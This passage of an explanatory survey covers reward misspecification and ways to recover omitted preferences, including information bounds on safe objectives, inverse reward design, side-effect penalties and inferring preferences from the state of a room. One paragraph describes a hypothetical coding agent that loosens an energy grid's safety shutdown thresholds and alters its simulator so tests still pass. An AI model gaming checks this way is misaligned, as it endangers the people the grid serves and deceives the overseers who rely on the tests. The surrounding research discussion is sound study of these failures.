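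The robot must also make changes slowly relative to how often the person checks. Suppose it starts with two hours of cleaning and eight of cooking. True utility is more sensitive to cleaning, so the person puts cleaning in the proxy, and the robot starts shifting hours from cooking to cleaning. True utility rises from 2.77 to a peak of 3.22 at five hours each, then falls. A person who checks after every hour shifted can stop the robot at the peak. If the robot shifts 7.9 hours between checks, only six minutes of cooking remain at the next check. A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even though the robot could reverse every change. The robot must also leave the person able to change the proxy or switch the robot off.

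Each remedy alone guarantees an improvement but not the best outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining them does. At each check, the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds everything else constant. This moves resources from where they matter least to where they matter most. The proof also assumes that returns never increase, that the resources needed per unit never fall, and that the compactness condition holds.

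The NeurIPS reviewers and Neth both object that a person must know U and C to work out sensitivities, and someone who knew U could simply give it to the robot. That's a fair criticism of the theorems, but people may be able to tell what is most pressing without knowing their whole utility function. For example, a family that has had no dinner can ask for more cooking without calculating sensitivities.

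Neth suggests a more modest procedure, which requires only that people can tell whether things are getting better or worse. They use the best proxy they can write, stop when things get worse, and try to write a better proxy. The procedure may never reach the best state, and things may get worse from the first step, but it avoids driving the omitted attributes as low as they can go.

### How much a designer would have to communicate

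*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information a person must supply to make an objective safe. It covers "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. A designer can use one to reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, which isn't possible when training an agent to imitate human actions.

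In the model, the true reward r* gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer sends the agent a message about r*, and the agent builds a proxy r̂ from it. The agent then learns how the world works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer can't revise the message afterwards.

The paper measures the content of the proxy by mutual information, I(r*; r̂), which is the average amount that knowing r̂ reduces uncertainty about r*. The unit is the bit, and the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one. If the message is k bits long, then

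k ≥ I(r*; r̂).

An agent can't learn more than k bits about r* from a k-bit message. So if a safe proxy needs a million bits of mutual information with r*, the designer must send at least a million bits, whether as code, comparisons or written principles.

The definition of catastrophe depends on two baselines. The first is the best policy someone could choose with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot running on an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a highly capable agent that optimises an arbitrary objective and might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold V† between the two and call any result below it catastrophic, so a catastrophe doesn't have to mean the end of humanity.

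Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information in any proxy that meets the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, q),

where

D(v, q) = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)).

Here p is a capable agent's probability of bringing about the outcome it aims for, averaged over the worlds it might be in, for whichever outcome makes that average highest. The number q reflects how well an agent does with an arbitrary objective. D is large when the threshold is far above what an agent with an arbitrary objective would achieve.

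In the paper's simplest case, each outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0), and q is the share that are safe. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe (q = 0.001), one in a million will turn out to be attainable, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. D is then about 4 bits. But the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. It is as if the outcomes were divided into a million groups and the agent will have access to just one. The proxy must have a good chance of ranking a safe outcome first in every group, so the requirement is about 4 × 1,000,000 = 4 million bits.

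Four million bits is only half a megabyte, but conveying that much information through preference comparisons would take at least four million of them. Marklund and colleagues suggest the numbers could be much larger for a coding agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

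That estimate is hard to accept as it stands. The bound depends on how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, not how many it takes to describe one in full, which may be terabytes. If a tenth of all outcomes were safe, a little over three bits would be enough, however long the logs were. The bound would reach a terabyte only if safe outcomes were rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion. They may be that rare if nearly every possible record is gibberish, but the paper doesn't establish this.

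The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Under that assumption, if the agent learned that the owner hates to see a red vase broken, it would know nothing more about a blue one. The bound doesn't apply to the simulated coffee arm of Merker and colleagues, because its rewards are far from independent. They all depend on the same four features, and if eight bits are enough for each weight, 32 bits specify the reward of every trajectory the arm could produce.

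Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and different groups are independent. The same formula holds, but p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that p could still be tiny, assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That assumption seems doubtful for many everyday details. For example, the outcomes in which a vase is intact form an enormous group, and a capable robot can nearly always reach one of them. The harm from a small omission therefore depends greatly on whether human preferences are mostly regular, like the coffee owner's, or full of exceptions that no one can infer from the rest.

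### Capability and a fixed objective

If the designer can send only a modest number of bits and the theorem's conditions hold, a sufficiently capable agent will do worse than the threshold. A weak agent is safe because it can't find the extreme outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that there is a useful range in between, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalise the agent for moving away from the uninformed policies and use a number λ to set how hard it optimises the proxy. As long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, some combination of a proxy and a positive λ beats the uninformed baseline on average, however few bits the designer sends.

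The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. Optimizing this proxy a little therefore improves the true reward slightly, on average. This result is much weaker than "limited capability is safe and useful" might suggest. The proof doesn't show how large the gain is or when to stop optimizing, and it concerns a proxy chosen to be helpful, whereas a designer who has forgotten something may have a worse one.

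*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies a similar penalty, which developers use to keep a trained language model close to its original behaviour. If errors in the proxy are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls slowly as its size grows, some policies score arbitrarily high on the proxy while their true utility stays about the same as before training. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, the best policy under the penalty improves true utility. So the penalty alone doesn't ensure that limited optimisation is useful, though the failure here is a lack of improvement rather than a disaster.

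More capability also does not always hurt, as Pan and colleagues found in four of the nine cases they tested. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They worry about failures that nobody has seen yet. They imagine a coding agent that runs an energy grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who anticipated this failure could rule it out, but would still have to anticipate all the others.

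That argument is strongest when the designer gets only one chance. In the simple case above, the designer needed 4 million bits because the message had to cover a million possible situations in advance. If the agent could first find out which outcomes were attainable and then ask, the designer would need only about 4 bits by the same calculation. Marklund and colleagues accept that continual updating should reduce the burden, and they list feedback on observed behaviour, questions from the agent and learning from the environment as ways to update. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have evidence that a few comparisons can sometimes repair a written reward.

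Another assumption of the theorem is that what the designer wants is independent of which outcomes are attainable. Learning from the environment conflicts with this assumption because people have already shaped most of the places where a robot will work. For example, a robot can break a vase only because someone bought it and has kept it intact.

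## Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent that knows which situations a designer had in mind can work out where to trust her reward function and where she may have overlooked something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) turns this idea into a calculation. Its agent treats the written reward as evidence about the true reward, as it might treat a demonstration or a push on its arm.

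In their running example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target across ground she expects to be grass and dirt. She rewards fast arrival, penalises grass and checks the result. Later the robot comes to a patch of lava. Her function has no penalty for lava, but a heavy one would not have changed the robot's behaviour on grass and dirt, so she had no reason to include or omit it. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

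People interpret speech in a similar way. If someone says some of the apples are red, listeners infer that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all". In inverse reward design, the alternatives are the other reward functions the designer could have written.

### From the proxy to the true reward

Let w̃ be the weights of the proxy the designer wrote, and let M̃ be the training environment she had in mind. The agent first works out how it would behave in M̃ under the proxy and records the average feature totals, φ̃, of that behaviour. For the engineer's robot, these might be the number of steps and the number of grass cells crossed.

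The true reward of that behaviour is w*·φ̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers are more likely to write a proxy the better its behaviour in training is by the true reward:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) = exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

This is the noisily rational model again, with reward functions as the options, and β now measures how good the designer is at reward design. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior over the true weights:

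P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the probability the agent gave to w before it saw the proxy. The normalising constant Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy v that the designer could have written:

Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃(v)) dv

where φ̃(v) stands for the feature totals that v would produce in training. Dividing by Z(w) matters because some candidate rewards give a high score to everything. Without the division, the agent would favour those candidates, since any behaviour looks good under them. With it, a candidate gains probability only if the designer's proxy did well compared with the other proxies she might have chosen.

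Z(w) is hard to compute because there are usually infinitely many possible proxies, and the agent has to solve a planning problem to find out what each one would make it do. In many uses of Bayes' rule, the normalizing constant can be skipped because it is the same for every candidate and cancels out, but the agent can't skip Z(w) because it changes with w.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a random sample of proxies, plans with each of them, and replaces the integral with a sum. They found that it helped to add the candidate w itself to the sample:

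Z(w) ≈ exp(β w·φ̃(w)) + exp(β w·φ̃(v₁)) + … + exp(β w·φ̃(vₙ))

The other approximation compares the behaviour with all possible trajectories instead of all possible proxies:

Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This constant comes from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method of learning from demonstrations. In effect, the agent plans with the proxy in the training environment, then learns from the resulting behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. β is larger when the agent trusts the designer more.

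### Three possible weights for lava

Suppose the lava feature counts the lava cells on a path. The training map has no lava, so the count is zero whatever proxy the designer writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both w·φ̃ and Z(w), and the posterior over the lava weight is the same as the prior. If the agent began with equal probabilities on lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, those probabilities are still equal after it reads the written reward.

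The agent now faces a new map, where the direct path takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, and the detour takes six steps. Each step reduces the total reward by 1.

| Lava weight | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −6 |
| 0 | −4 | −6 |
| +10 | +6 | −6 |
| Average | −4 | −6 |
| Worst case | −14 | −6 |

An agent that maximises expected reward crosses the lava to save two steps, as does an agent that takes the written reward literally and gives lava a weight of zero. They make the same choice because the reward is a weighted sum, so a path's average reward equals its reward under the average weights. Planning with the whole posterior is therefore the same as planning with its mean. The spread of the weights doesn't affect the choice, which would be the same if the possible lava weights were −1,000, 0 and +1,000. A more pessimistic prior could change the choice, because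 the detour has the higher expected reward once the average lava weight falls below −2.

An agent that plans for the worst case compares −14 for crossing the unfamiliar cell with −6 for going around it, and takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the robot to do this, but the same rule also makes it avoid good things. If the unfamiliar cell holds a pot of gold worth 10, the robot has the same posterior, so it takes the same detour and gets −6 instead of +6.

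If the three weights really were equally likely, crossing would be better by 2 on average, and an owner who accepts the axioms of expected utility should want the robot to cross. The detour therefore needs another justification. Perhaps nobody believes the equal probabilities, which only express ignorance. Or perhaps designers tend to remember what they want the robot to seek and forget the hazards, so whatever they left out is more likely to be bad. That tendency would justify a more pessimistic prior, under which even an agent that maximises expected reward might take the detour.

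A learner can also be cautious without planning for the worst case. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar grid world in which the learner knows almost every reward, but its initial estimate for one tile has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When the learner plans with the mean of its posterior, the route over that tile has an expected return of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for the other route, so it crosses the tile. When it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of the route over the tile drops to 2.7, so it goes around. Subtracting more standard deviations makes the learner more cautious, but someone still has to choose how many to subtract.

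### Measuring the worst case

Worst-case planning also depends on how the designer encodes the features. Suppose the lava feature counts lava cells avoided rather than lava cells crossed. The detour now scores 1 on this feature and the direct path scores 0, and the possible weights become +10, 0 and −10. The gap between the two paths is the same as before under each weight. But the direct path is now worth −4 under every weight, while the detour could be worth as little as −16, so the cautious agent walks through the lava.

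Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deal with this by measuring rewards against a reference point, and they compared three:

- The initial state: a very uncertain robot then tends to stay where it is.
- The average features from training: the robot then tries to reproduce what it would have encountered there.
- The other available trajectories: the robot then looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate reward.

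The training average worked best in their preliminary tests. They think this is because the new maps resembled the training map, so a familiar kind of path was usually available. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

The agent must also decide whether to take the worst case once for a whole trajectory or separately at each step. Suppose a path crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, and one candidate reward gives lava −10 and ice +10, while the other reverses them. The path scores 0 under both candidates, so its worst case over the whole trajectory is 0. If the agent takes the worst case at each step instead, the path scores −20, which is not its score under either candidate.

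The step-by-step rule is too pessimistic here, but it was much more robust in the tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because their agent uses a limited sample of weights from the posterior. The step-by-step rule keeps the agent safe if one sampled reward penalises lava and another penalises ice, whereas a single worst case for the whole path requires one sampled reward that penalises every dangerous terrain.

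### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in 2017 in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The true reward favoured reaching the target quickly, staying off grass and avoiding lava. The main measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the two easier versions, the robot had features that indicated the terrain type. One version tested for side effects by adding lava, whose feature had always been zero in training. The other tested for reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that agreed about every training cell, but lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. If the proxy relied on the first sensor, a robot that followed it literally would have gone towards the lava. A reward based on the other sensor explained the training behaviour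 equally well, so the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell instead of terrain features. The numbers were drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Two methods were used to turn the 50 numbers into a reward. The first was a linear regression, fitted to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains, that predicted the reward directly from the numbers. The second used a classifier to label each cell as target, dirt or grass, and the proxy then assigned a reward to the label.

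The robot touched lava less often when it used inverse reward design with cautious planning than when it optimised the proxy literally. With raw observations, it did about as well as in the easier versions, although nobody had given it any concept of lava. The classifier made the problem much harder for every method because it had to put lava into one of three wrong categories, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as the target.

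The experiment used no human subjects. The researchers drew the proxies at random in the easier versions and fixed them by hand in the harder ones. The results therefore show that the method works when designers err in the way the model assumes, but not whether designers do so. The grid-world study by Booth and colleagues gives the assumption mixed support. Functions that worked in the easy layout often failed in the hard one, as the model would predict. However, most participants made the same mistake, whereas the model treats errors as independent noise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic errors among the problems they left for later.

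The method also assumes that a weighted sum of the robot's features can express the true reward. If the robot's only features were the amounts of red, green and blue in the terrain, probably no weights would rank lava, dirt and grass correctly, so the posterior would contain no good reward function.

A further weakness is that the method assumes the designer noticed everything in the training environment. If she overlooked a laptop there, the method counts her approval of a path that runs over it as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter.

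### Newer forms of caution

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) apply worst-case planning with a reference policy, a known way of behaving that people consider acceptable, in place of the training environment. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The agent then chooses the policy that does best under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation.

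They derive a formula for the worst case. Let G be a policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy, and let χ² measure how differently the two policies spread their time over states and actions. The improvement in true reward is then at least

r·G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

When r = 0.6, a policy with G = 1 and χ² = 1.25 is sure to improve the true reward by at least 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. A more extreme policy with G = 1.5 and χ² = 4.5 has a higher proxy reward, but its guaranteed minimum improvement is only 0.9 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.3, so the cautious agent prefers the first policy.

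States that the reference policy never visits are the equivalent of lava here. The correlation doesn't limit how bad they might be, so in theory the agent should avoid them entirely. Liu and colleagues tested the method on the pandemic, insulin, traffic and tomato tasks and on a language model. Its worst-case returns were better than those of an earlier method that optimises a single proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy, and it stayed competitive on the true reward. But the scores exclude runs that entered states the reference policy never visits. The researchers report the time spent in such states separately and regard handling them reliably as an open problem.

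They also worry that guarding against every conceivable reward makes an agent too cautious. A second version of their method therefore considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It did best when the feature list was right but did worse when the true reward included features missing from the list, while the general version hardly changed. This weakness matters for recovering omitted details because the list is usually incomplete. Both versions need a value for r, which the researchers chose separately for each task, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

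*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes an agent that keeps several estimates of how good each action is and collects several ratings of it. The agent discounts the reward when there is disagreement among the estimates or among the ratings. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in grid worlds. However, the ratings came from three simulated annotators. The method also assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest, but a detail that everyone overlooks would produce no disagreement.

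### Designing a reward for one environment at a time

Caution limits the damage from a missing weight but doesn't recover the weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the key to fixing misspecified objectives would be using the posterior to ask the designer more questions. Three later methods consult the designer again in different ways.

The simplest asks for more reward functions. Designers normally look for one function that works in all their test environments, and often find that a change that fixes one environment breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate function for each environment. The agent treats each one as an independent piece of evidence about a common true reward and multiplies the likelihoods:

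P(w* = w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, M̃ₙ)

Averaging the functions would not work, as the coffee arm example shows. On one table, a detour takes 3 extra seconds and avoids 4 seconds near the laptop. The designer wants the detour and sets the laptop penalty to 10 per second, though anything above 0.75 would do. On a second table, the detour would take 6 extra seconds and avoid only 2 near the laptop. She prefers the direct path there and leaves the penalty at 0, though anything below 3 would do. The average penalty is 5, which wrongly sends the arm on the second detour. Her chosen paths on the two tables instead point to a penalty between 0.75 and 3, which includes the owner's actual figure of 2.

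Ratner and colleagues compared this process with ordinary joint design in two user studies. Thirty people recruited online set sliders for a grid world with five training environments, and 60 did the same for a simulated robot arm. The arm's four features were its distances from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. The researchers measured how long each method took, how easy people found it to use, and the regret in new environments, meaning how far the robot's true reward fell short of the best possible.

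Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average than joint design and led to 69.8% less regret. In the grid world, the average rating for ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49. Separate design still had lower regret when Ratner and colleagues applied inverse reward design to the jointly designed functions, so the gain did not come from the inference alone.

In follow-up experiments, dividing the problem helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two features, the trade-off was easy with either method, and with all five, the designer faced the whole problem in every environment. Separate design saved significant time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

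These studies test how well people can set weights, which is a different skill from remembering what matters. The researchers had already chosen the features, and participants saw the correct trajectory and had to find weights that reproduced it. The robot also planned with the mean of the posterior, so it applied no extra caution to features that never appeared in training.

### Asking the designer to compare reward functions

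Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) identify a gap in the original method in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. A finished reward function shows which behaviour the designer considers best in training, but little about how she ranks the rest. In their example, a traveller designing a flight-shopping assistant would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. After some tuning, the assistant picks the right flight, a nonstop one for $7, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. When it chooses from the next set of flights, the assistant buys a cheap overnight one.

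An agent using active inverse reward design would ask her to choose between two reward functions, one that selects a $6 overnight flight and one that selects an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but her choice of the second function shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

The agent selects the question whose answer it expects to be most informative about the true reward r*. The information gain is

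H(answer) − average of H(answer | r*),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the agent thinks the two answers equally likely, the first term is 1 bit. If the designer would be sure of her answer whatever her true reward, the second term is 0 and the question is worth a full bit. If she would be tossing a coin, the second term is also 1 and the question is worthless.

The designer can answer either by picking the best of a few complete reward functions after looking at the behaviour each produces, or by tuning the weights of one or a few features while the agent holds the others fixed. Mindermann and colleagues give several reasons for asking about reward functions rather than comparisons of behaviour. Tuning a single weight covers many reward functions at once, and any behaviour the designer sees is the best for some reward function, so it should make more sense to her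 than a random trajectory.

They tested the method on flights described by 20 features and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After about five questions, the method led to better behaviour in new environments than the original method, even when the small sets of reward functions used in the questions were chosen at random. Choosing the questions for their information value improved the results further.

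In another test, the true reward included interactions between features, so no weighted sum could express it. An agent that assumed a weighted sum became nearly certain of its answer but still performed badly in new environments. An agent that allowed for interactions did well, even though the questions involved only simple weighted sums. Low uncertainty is therefore a poor sign of success unless the true reward is among the candidates the agent considers.

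All the answers came from a simulated designer who made errors exactly as the agent assumed, which probably makes the method look better than it is. The method also can't learn the lava weight from a map without lava, because two reward functions that differ only in that weight produce identical behaviour there, and the designer has no basis for choosing between them. Mindermann and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest that the agent could also design new environments.

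### Showing the designer a new environment

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the designer writes a reward function for a few environments. The robot computes a posterior over the intended reward, then searches for an environment in which a revised function would be most informative and shows it to the designer. She revises the function until the behaviour looks right, either in the new environment alone or in all of them together, and the process repeats. This is meant to reveal failures during design that she would otherwise discover after deployment.

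The researchers tried this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. The reward had six features, including progress, control effort and distance to other cars. With simulated designers, letting the robot choose new environments led to lower regret than choosing them at random or picking the most crowded ones. Crowding was a poor guide to which environments a designer needs to see. One revealing case was a nearly empty road where the car crashed into one of only two other vehicles.

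Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew their true reward functions, so He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation, such as colliding, leaving the road or stopping. The robot's choice of environments led to the fewest violations on average in new environments. The experts also judged some of the proposed cases to be clear failures even though they involved none of these violations. In several of these, the car narrowly missed another vehicle.

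This method comes closest to recovering a detail the designer forgot. If the robot shows her a table with a laptop on it, she may see the arm pass over the laptop and realise she needs a new feature. The procedure in He and Dragan lets her add one partway through. The robot then works out how the behaviour produced by each earlier reward function scores on the new feature, and recomputes the posterior.

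That recalculation can introduce an error because it treats the earlier functions as if the designer could have put a weight on the laptop. Functions she wrote for tables without a laptop cause no error, because the laptop total was zero. But if she overlooked a laptop on an earlier table, the formula treats the missing weight as deliberate.

The search also takes a lot of computation, since the robot must solve a planning problem for every sampled reward in every candidate environment. The robot can propose only environments that its simulator can produce. He and Dragan varied the positions of cars and cones, so their robot could find a dangerous arrangement of cones but not a flooded road.

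## Reading preferences from the state of the world

In 2019, Shah and colleagues proposed that a robot could learn people's preferences from the state of their surroundings, because people have already arranged the places they act in to suit themselves. For example, if the reward function for Alice's robot mentions only a purple door, the robot can't learn from it whether she minds a broken vase. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which suggests that she does.

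The state of a room reveals the most about preferences that take effort to satisfy. Shah and Krasheninnikov contrast an intact vase with a dusty one. Alice has to watch her step to keep the vase intact, which she would do under only a few of the reward functions she might have. A vase gathers dust under most of them, so the dust reveals little about her preferences. The room is therefore a good source for the details that the frame problem leads designers to omit, since people often already keep those things as they like them.

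### How much an intact vase proves

Suppose the robot begins with a 50% probability that Alice cares about the vase. If she cares, the chance that it is still intact when the robot arrives is 0.99. If she doesn't, she walks past carelessly and the chance is 0.5. The robot sees an intact vase, so

P(cares | intact) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66.

If Alice never walked near the vase, it would be intact whether she cared about it or not. The chance of finding it intact is then 1 in both cases, so the robot's estimate of the probability that she cares stays at 50%. The same would be true of a steel vase, so the robot needs to know how the world works before it can learn anything about her preferences from the room.

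It also needs some idea of what Alice has been doing. If it thinks there is a 50% chance she never went near the vase, the two figures become 0.995 and 0.75, and the probability rises only to 0.57. If she walked past five times, with the same risk each time, they become 0.95 and 0.03, and the probability rises to 0.97.

### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues call their algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It assumes that Alice acted for T steps before the robot arrived and left the world in the observed state s₀. A history τ is any trajectory of that length that ends in s₀. If Alice's weights are w, the probability of the observed state is

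p(s₀ | w) = the sum of p(τ | w) over every history τ that ends in s₀.

The probability p(τ | w) is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each of Alice's actions, and each resulting state. At each step, the noisily rational model gives the probabilities of her possible actions based on the total reward she can expect after each one.

The algorithm then searches for the weights that make s₀ most likely:

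1. Start with a guess at w.
2. Weigh each history that could have led to s₀ by its probability under that guess.
3. Average the feature totals of those histories. Subtract the totals that Alice would produce on average, from the same starting points, if the guess were right.
4. Change each weight in proportion to the difference, and repeat.

(If chance affects what happens, the calculation has an extra term that corrects for luck.)

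In the vase example, suppose the first guess gives broken vases a weight of zero. No history that ends with an intact vase contains a step with a broken one. A simulated Alice with zero weight on broken vases sometimes walks into the vase and breaks it, so her average run contains, say, two steps with a broken vase. The difference is 0 − 2 = −2, so the weight becomes negative. The simulated Alice then takes more care, and the difference shrinks. But if the vase was never in her way, she doesn't break it even at zero weight, so the difference is zero and the robot learns nothing.

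Shah and colleagues add up the histories step by step with dynamic programming, so the program never has to list them all. This gives a single best estimate of w rather than a full posterior. They also tried sampling from the posterior, which was slower and noisier.

Jeon and colleagues apply their general formula to the same evidence by treating s₀ as Alice's choice from all possible states. They score each state by the average reward of the histories that end there. This is simpler, but it gives an implausibly roundabout history as much weight as a likely one.

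The robot shouldn't simply maximise the inferred reward. The observed state probably scores highest under that reward, so the robot would tend to do nothing. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a dissertation on this line of work, calls the problem a "status quo bias". The 2019 method therefore adds the two sets of weights:

w_final = w_Alice + λ·w_written

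The number λ sets how much the written reward counts, and the researchers tuned it by hand.

### Penalising change instead

The rival approach is to discourage large changes of any kind, without working out what anyone wants. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Their penalty is

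d(s; s′) = the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The agent's reward at each step is then the written reward minus β times d, where β here sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot can stand in 20 places and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes 40 states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 40. Once the vase breaks, it can reach only 20, so d = 0.5.

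In small grid worlds, Shah and colleagues compared their method with this penalty, with a cruder penalty on any change in the features, and with a robot that followed the written reward literally.

| Test | Desired behaviour | Written reward alone | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Go around it | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
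| Toy train | Break neither the vase nor the moving train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Harvest apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Keep the train running, as the written reward specifies | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Keep the train running without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
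| Far-away vase | Go around it | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The researchers designed these worlds to show the method's properties, including a weakness, so the number of successes means little and the reasons for them are more informative.

In the toy train test, the penalty on changed features made the robot step on the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The new method gave no weight to the train's position, since the train moves around its track whatever Alice wants.

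In the apple test, the written reward was zero everywhere. Alice's basket had started empty, and the robot found two apples in it. The robot inferred that she wanted apples in the basket and picked more.

In the battery tests, the train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two spare batteries, and the robot found one spare left and the train running. It inferred that she wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked batteries, because a wish to get rid of them would explain the scene almost as well. The second inference did no harm in these tests, but it might in a house with many spare batteries.

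In the last test, the vase was far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, but it stood on the robot's route. The robot gave broken vases a weight near zero and walked through the vase.

### Where a general penalty helps and where it fails

Relative reachability protects the far-away vase because breaking it would make every state with an intact vase unreachable. The penalty for this doesn't depend on where Alice used to walk.

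The penalty on change also fails the hard battery test, for a related reason. The robot can't get a used battery back, so the penalty applies when it puts one in the train. The penalty doesn't apply if the train runs down, because that would also have happened if the robot had done nothing. Making the penalty smaller doesn't help, because the written reward is only for standing at the purple door, and a penalty that discourages change can't supply a goal the designer left out.

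Krakovna and colleagues rely on the written reward to separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. In their example, a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs. This works as long as the reward function includes a reward for the omelette.

The choice of baseline also matters. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it can't be undone. In another world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, some versions of the penalty make the agent collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. Using what would have happened without only the latest action as the baseline avoids both failures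 in these tests. However, this baseline can miss other side effects. If a car on a winding road would crash whenever the agent did nothing, the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

A related method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue other reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that this penalty prevented side effects in simple environments, even with randomly chosen reward functions.

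Krakovna and colleagues expected Shah and colleagues' method to make a robot interfere with moving things, as in the sushi example, because the method uses the starting state as its baseline. The toy train is some evidence against this, since the robot left it running. But the train follows a fixed track and the robot knew exactly how it moved, so a room with other people in it would be a harder test.

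### When the robot doesn't know what happened before

In those comparisons, the robot knew where Alice had started. Shah and colleagues also tested it without that information, so it treated every starting state as equally likely.

Most of the inferred weights were weaker when the robot didn't know the starting point. For example, the basket might already have contained an apple or two, in which case Alice had picked fewer and presumably cared less about them. The robot still harvested apples, avoided the nearby vase and delivered the battery. It also no longer concluded that Alice liked carpets, a mistake it had made with a known starting point because her likely routes crossed them.

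When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the far-away vase too. She might have started at the purple door, where her shortest route would have gone through the vase, so finding it intact suggested that she cared about it. In fact she had started elsewhere, and the intact vase was no evidence that she cared. The robot would have made the same detour even if she hadn't. Its extra caution was lucky in this case and would usually do little harm.

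The robot must also assume how many steps, T, Alice has been acting for. If T is too small, almost any goal could explain her few actions, and the robot learns little. If T is too large, the robot still learns what to avoid but gets worse at inferring tasks. For example, if it assumes Alice spent 100 steps collecting only two apples, it will infer that she doesn't want apples much.

### From grid worlds to learned models

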